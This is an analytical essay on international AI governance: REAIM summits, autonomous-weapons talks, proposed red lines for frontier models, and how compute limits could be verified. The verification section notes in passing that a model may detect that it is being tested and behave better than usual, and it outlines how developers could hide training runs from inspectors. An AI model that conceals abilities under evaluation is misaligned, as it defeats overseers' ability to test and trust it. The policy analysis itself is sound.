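The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, but not China, endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action" that included human control over nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and the United States and China did not sign.

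At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing governments promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 governments had endorsed it, mostly American allies and partners, but not China or Russia. An early version also promised human control over nuclear weapons, but American officials removed that promise before they opened the text to other governments.

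None of these texts is binding. They may still have some effect inside the armed forces that endorsed them, since a defence ministry can require review by senior officials in its own rules. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a ministry has done this.

### Why rights and weapons went further than frontier models

Proposals for a treaty on frontier models exist, but governments have never opened negotiations on one. The talks in Geneva, though disappointing, have gone further.

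Negotiators working on the Council of Europe's AI convention and on autonomous weapons had older law to build on. European governments have had binding human rights duties since the 1950s, and the convention mostly applies those duties to AI. Weapons diplomats could start from the existing rules on protecting civilians. Delegates who want rules for frontier models have no settled duty to extend, because international law has never limited how capable software may be.

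Some weapons negotiations also had narrower subjects than the talks on AI. The best precedent from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies depended on it. The device and the injury were easy to picture. "Autonomous weapon" is a much looser category, since it may include missile defences that navies have used for decades, and this vagueness has probably delayed the Geneva talks by several years. "Frontier model" is looser still, because its meaning changes with every new release.

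Standing institutions also helped. The Council of Europe has a secretariat, a treaty office and decades of experience drafting conventions, and CCW members have to meet even when interest is low. The AI summits, by contrast, depend on a country offering to host the next one.

These advantages explain how the talks started better than they explain the results. Governments agreed on the rights convention partly because its drafters left out defence, made coverage of national security optional and let each government decide how to treat companies. The same three concessions would leave very little of a treaty on frontier models, because companies would be its subject and security agencies are among their most important customers.

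### When the most important states stay outside

Critics can point out that these treaties do not bind the governments with the most dangerous technology. China has not signed the rights convention, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. Russia and the United States helped to weaken the Geneva mandate. When talks require consensus, those governments take part but dilute the text. The other governments could write a stronger text by majority vote, but those governments wouldn't join it.

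Many campaigners now prefer majority decisions to consensus. After the failed conference of 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, compared the talks with those on landmines and cluster munitions, in which governments gave up on consensus and wrote treaties elsewhere. Another possible venue is the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots favours because it is open to states outside the CCW and no single state can stop the talks there.

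The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, yet the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and many countries destroyed their stockpiles. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three could also discourage exports and make the weapons harder to buy openly, but it would do less about the drones that the big powers build for themselves. Countries might also leave the treaty if they faced a serious threat. Five European states that border Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

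The case for going ahead without the big powers is much weaker for frontier models than for autonomous drones. More than a hundred countries could plausibly make or buy an autonomous drone, so an agreement among 100 of them would bind many potential users. Hardly any of those countries could train a frontier model, and they would have no control over one that an American or Chinese laboratory used only in its own country.

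## Red lines: the proposals, the checks they need and why none is agreed

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out when a frontier model's risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025, but they still do not seem to have produced any. Campaigners, company executives and smaller groups of leaders have suggested limits of their own. The United States and China have not jointly accepted any limit on a frontier model's capabilities.

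### What became of the Seoul promise

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made the promise sound firmer than it was, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the AI Seoul Summit statement, ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, and called the proposals an "ambition". They didn't choose a government to lead the work, but they listed what an assessment might consider, including a model's abilities and tendencies, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people are likely to misuse it and how many people it reaches.

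*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements about such thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Three of its six authors worked at the OECD, and one of the OECD's expert groups heard the preliminary results before the Paris summit (OECD, 2025).

Respondents generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. They thought a company should disclose when a model crosses one, but did not agree on what else the company should do. They were divided over thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training, which are easy to measure but easy to game. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate.

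On 7 February 2025, three days before the leaders' summit opened in Paris, Britain's testing institute and the OECD held a panel there on risk thresholds for frontier AI. The OECD's notice for the panel, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cites the ambition ministers had stated in Seoul. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the panel included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office.

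Their discussion helps to explain why nobody had a number ready. American aviation regulators say that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They can set such a limit because airlines have flown for decades and investigators have studied the crashes. Frontier models are new, change constantly and do many different things, so there is little history from which to estimate how often one will cause a disaster. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The panel left open what anyone should do when a model crosses a threshold. (The British technology ministry did provide an email address for suggestions.)

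The leaders did not take the subject further. *AI risk thresholds*, a paper written for the summit by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had proposed that they start by agreeing that international, standardised thresholds were needed, but their statement contains no such agreement. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the programme also left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks. A commentary in Taipei Times (2025) said the summit should have set clearer capability thresholds and a deadline for binding international laws.

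Ministers promised in Seoul to bring proposals to each other. That promise led to a survey of experts and a panel, which is some progress, but the survey is not one of the proposals they promised.

### What counts as a red line

Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold as a level of ability that a model may reach only with adequate safeguards. A red line marks an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. If a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but filters blocked the answers, a capability threshold might still allow the company to release it, while a red line would bar the company from having the model at all.

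The researchers acknowledge that not everyone uses this definition. Many people also use "red line" for a ban on conduct, such as letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Bans on conduct are easier to agree on because they don't restrict the technology itself. They are also weaker, because a government may learn of a breach only after it has happened.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from an earlier group of scientists at IDAIS, called for developers to prove in advance that their models would stay within limits. The proof could come from rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematics. Regulators usually have to find evidence of danger before they can stop a product, and this proposal would reverse that. If governments applied it strictly today, it would also stop many releases, because researchers still lack reliable ways to show that a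 highly capable model is safe.

The best-known campaign is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The demand doesn't specify the red lines, but the signatories want them to be verifiable and to build on existing agreements and company promises. According to the OECD, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and 50 organisations backed the launch on 22 September 2025.

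Governments had not opened negotiations on such an agreement by early December 2026, so they will almost certainly miss the deadline. No government appears to have adopted that date. Leaving the red lines unnamed probably helped the organisers collect signatures, but it also left friendly foreign ministries without a draft to put to other governments.

### Trump's offer on biological weapons

The day after that launch, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and would use an AI system to verify compliance. He didn't explain how the system would work, and his proposal would put no limit on AI itself.

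Software might help find laboratories that deserve a closer look by comparing equipment orders, scientific papers and satellite images, but it could not show what happens inside a laboratory closed to outsiders. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* recounts how governments' talks on a protocol for checking compliance collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft text. Even with an AI system, governments would still have to agree on what inspectors may visit and who sees the results.

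### The proposals of September 2026

Calls for limits on AI came from several sources within three weeks in September 2026. On the 7th, UN human rights chief Volker Türk asked for international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his complaint that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) reported that he also wanted independent verification and common safety limits. Türk speaks for a UN office and cannot commit any government.

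Five days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Unlike a red line, pacing limits how fast developers improve their models without forbidding any ability. It also requires the companies to keep agreeing on speed.

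On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most significant proposal from governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It makes three requests. Companies should accept mandatory pre-deployment testing by independent evaluators with enough access. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

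The text had 22 signatories at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* counts them as 22 states, but two are Finnish and one is the Commission's president. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

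The call is a mild limit on AI. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. They also didn't specify the thresholds, and crossing one would lead governments to meet, but not necessarily to stop a model. But the call revives the Seoul idea with the support of heads of government, and it connects thresholds to a body that could act on them. DCNews, relaying an interview with Politico, reports that Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject it merely for being under the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject.

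Two days later, Amodei asked the Security Council to begin with narrow agreements, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and international reporting of serious incidents.

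The ban would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop these weapons by any means and requires them to stop others on their territory from doing so. It would add something if it also required governments to make developers test for this ability before release. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders also asked for common tests, so a company and 20 countries wanted similar things that week.

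The governments replied in general terms. France called for an international framework and China for emergency response mechanisms. Britain pointed to its coming G20 presidency, and the United States again opposed a global regulator. In Hürriyet Daily News' account, none of the four addressed the bioweapons ban. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Trump had already told the General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

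A more specific proposal came on 24 September from three civil society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. This limit would be harder to define than a weapons ban. Engineers already use models to write code, so a rule would have to distinguish models that help engineers from systems that run the research.

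American and Chinese specialists have also suggested limits on military uses of AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack those systems, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that neither government had endorsed the proposals. The proposals have a better starting point than most others because they extend Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

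### How one government could check another

A hypothetical agreement between governments might require anyone training a model with more than 10^25 operations to tell inspectors and let them test it before anyone uses it. EU law presumes that models above this threshold have high-impact capabilities. To enforce the agreement, inspectors would have to locate the chips, work out what they are being used for and examine the finished model.

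| What inspectors check | How they could do it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, visits | Smuggled chips and chips sold before the records began |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Training spread over many small sites |
| Training runs | Logs, tamper-resistant hardware, repeating part of a run | Training disguised as ordinary use |
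| Test results | Outside tests on the model that the company actually uses | Abilities that a model conceals or gains later |

The first two checks rely mostly on familiar methods. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a large data centre needs a lot of land, cooling and electricity. An inspector who knows the number of chips can estimate how long a forbidden run would take. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, ten thousand chips would do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the limit in about 29 days. An annual visit could easily miss such a run.

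The limit would weaken as algorithms and distributed training improved. If better algorithms halved the computing needed to produce a given ability, the developer could reach that ability after 5 × 10^24 operations, half the limit, without telling anyone. It could also divide the ten thousand chips among 20 sites of 500 each, which would be harder to spot from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts both kinds of progress among the core difficulties of verification.

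Identifying the work a chip is doing is harder still. The same chips are used to train models and to answer customers' questions, so a developer could disguise a training run as ordinary service. One remedy is a chip that can run finished models but not train new ones. Another, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is a secure device built into the hardware that can report or block certain uses. The device would have to survive attacks by a government that owns the chip and can afford to take thousands apart.

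Inspectors also need to see enough to do their job without learning how to copy the model. A data centre that both sides trust, because they have examined its hardware beforehand, could help. The developer would load the model there, and inspectors would receive only the test results. They would still have to confirm that the tested model was the one the developer used elsewhere, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which the hardware cannot prevent.

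*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists several measures whose development "must be started early", including FlexHEGs, trusted data centres, chips restricted to certain tasks, better protection of model weights, and bringing existing chips together and tracking them. So in mid-2025, much of what strict verification would need still had to be developed or organised. Governments could already combine satellite images, sales records, intelligence and reports from employees. They would then have a reasonable chance of noticing a very large secret data centre, but a much poorer chance of noticing a disguised training run in a known one.

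Some of this work would be useful even without a treaty, because a government that can't tell what its companies are training needs many of the same tools to enforce its own laws.

### How much detection is enough

A check can make an agreement hold without catching every breach. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that keeping a deal is worth 3 to a government, cheating unseen is worth 5, and cheating and being caught is worth 0. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, cheating is worth 3.5 on average (70 per cent of 5), so the government does better by cheating. If the chance is 50 per cent, the average falls to 2.5, and the government does better by keeping the deal.

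The two options are equal when 5 × (1 − p) = 3, where p is the chance of detection. This gives p = 0.4, so keeping the deal is the better option only if the chance of detection is above 40 per cent.

Several weak checks can together reach a 40 per cent chance of detection. Three methods that each have a 16 per cent chance of spotting a breach will catch it about 41 per cent of the time if they work independently, which they won't if the same trick defeats all three. A yearly inspection with a 12 per cent chance of success also passes 40 per cent after four years, but by then the forbidden model would probably be finished and in use.

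The required chance of detection also depends on the other numbers. If a secret lead in AI were worth 10 instead of 5, it would have to reach 70 per cent. If a cheater who was caught ended up with minus 5 instead of nothing, 20 per cent would be enough. Governments could therefore compensate for mediocre inspections with heavier penalties, such as cutting off access to chips, though imposing them on the United States or China would be difficult.

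Cheating may also be less attractive than this. If both governments came to believe that a runaway model would endanger the country that built it as much as any other, racing while the other side holds back would be worth only 2, less than mutual restraint.

| One government's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Neither side now gains by betraying a partner that keeps its word. Both could still end up racing, because a government that holds back alone gets 0. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 2.4 on average and racing is worth 1.8. If it thinks the chance is 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. Holding back is worth at least as much as racing only if it thinks the chance is 50 per cent or higher.

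The obstacle is now trust. Both governments want the same result, but each has to believe that the other does too. Inspections would serve mainly to reassure, which is easier than catching a determined cheat, because a government that wants to be believed has a reason to open its data centres. But a developer that stands to make a fortune may value a secret lead at 5 even if its government values it at 2, so each government would have to police its own industry before it could reassure the other.

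### Competition and verification as obstacles

Trump has made the argument from competition most plainly. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he told the General Assembly, "and we're going to keep it that way." A government that thinks this lead will bring wealth and military strength has little reason to give it up in an agreement. Anthropic accepts part of the argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped.

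Yoshua Bengio, who spoke to the Security Council after the executives, replied that the race "is not a law of nature" but results from choices that companies make, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He is right, though a company that chooses differently by itself may only lose its place to a rival. Competitors have restrained each other before, which is a better reply. The Toda Peace Institute notes that governments designed nuclear safeguards for rivals as well as friends, when Washington and Moscow trusted each other even less than Washington and Beijing do now.

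Competition also explains the absence of some limits much better than others. Governments have agreed on neither a pause nor a rule that no public model may help a stranger make a nerve agent. A pause would take away the leading country's lead, but the nerve agent rule would put it at very little disadvantage, provided that its rivals' companies had to follow the rule too.

Weak verification looks like a more technical obstacle. If inspectors can't tell training from ordinary use, a government that signs in good faith may fall behind one that cheats. But states have accepted bans they couldn't verify, including the ban on biological weapons, and in 2024 Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons without inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that better verification tools could make an agreement easier to reach, as they have in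 the past.

The Biological Weapons Convention also supports the sceptics, because the Soviet Union joined it and still ran a large secret weapons programme. A government would be unwise to give up a military advantage just because a rival has signed a treaty. The difficulty of verification therefore seems a real obstacle to limits on secret training, where a breach could bring a large advantage. It is a poor excuse for refusing limits on products that anybody can buy, because other governments can buy and test them.

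### Disagreement over benefits and over the risk

Many governments would ask what they stand to gain. A limit on training might lock in today's ranking, in which the United States and China have the most capable models and everyone else buys access. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg and his guest Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discuss how differently developed and developing countries see the dangers of AI. A government that worries mainly about being shut out may see a new restriction as part of that problem.

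A limit could, however, come with a share of the benefits. The Finnish and Norwegian call asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access", and for scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. Kenya and South Africa signed it. They are only two African governments, but their signatures show that a developing country can support strict testing if the offer includes help. A high threshold also would not restrict a country that has no frontier developer. Disagreement about benefits could delay a universal treaty for years, but it does little to explain why the United States and China have not accepted a limit between themselves.

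Doubt about the risk is probably a larger obstacle in Washington. Trump dismisses the idea that AI could kill everyone, and scientists disagree about whether people could lose control of it. A president who doesn't believe in the danger will see only the drawbacks of a red line, however good the inspections are.

The best reply is that governments don't wait for certainty with other severe dangers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there were a 2 per cent chance that unrestricted models would lead to an engineered pandemic and a million deaths, and that a testing rule would halve this chance. The rule would save 10,000 lives on average, even though the pandemic would probably never have happened. But nobody can defend the 2 per cent figure, and a sceptic can choose one a thousand times smaller. The same rule would then save ten lives on average, and the useful research it held back might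 matter more.

Still, doubt about runaway AI doesn't justify rejecting every limit. Officials who think human extinction is far-fetched can accept that the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were real. Trump thought biological weapons dangerous enough to offer a new international verification system. A ban on AI that helps make such weapons would address a danger he already takes seriously.

The four explanations therefore explain fairly well why there is no pause or cap on training. They explain less well why there is no narrow rule on weapons assistance, which would require the leading countries to give up little, which outsiders could partly check, and whose purpose almost nobody disputes. The reason may simply be that governments can agree with the existing texts without having a draft rule to accept or refuse. The Seoul ministers made no one responsible for thresholds, the Global Call contained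 no list of red lines, and the Finnish and Norwegian text asks states to "explore" an institution.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. That may be true of political will. The hacking incidents of 2026 were apparently too mild to create it, although they did prompt 22 leaders to sign a text calling for more than the previous two summit declarations did. But the technical work takes time however frightened governments are. They could agree on a limit within weeks of a disaster but would still have to wait for tamper-resistant chips if nobody had started developing them.
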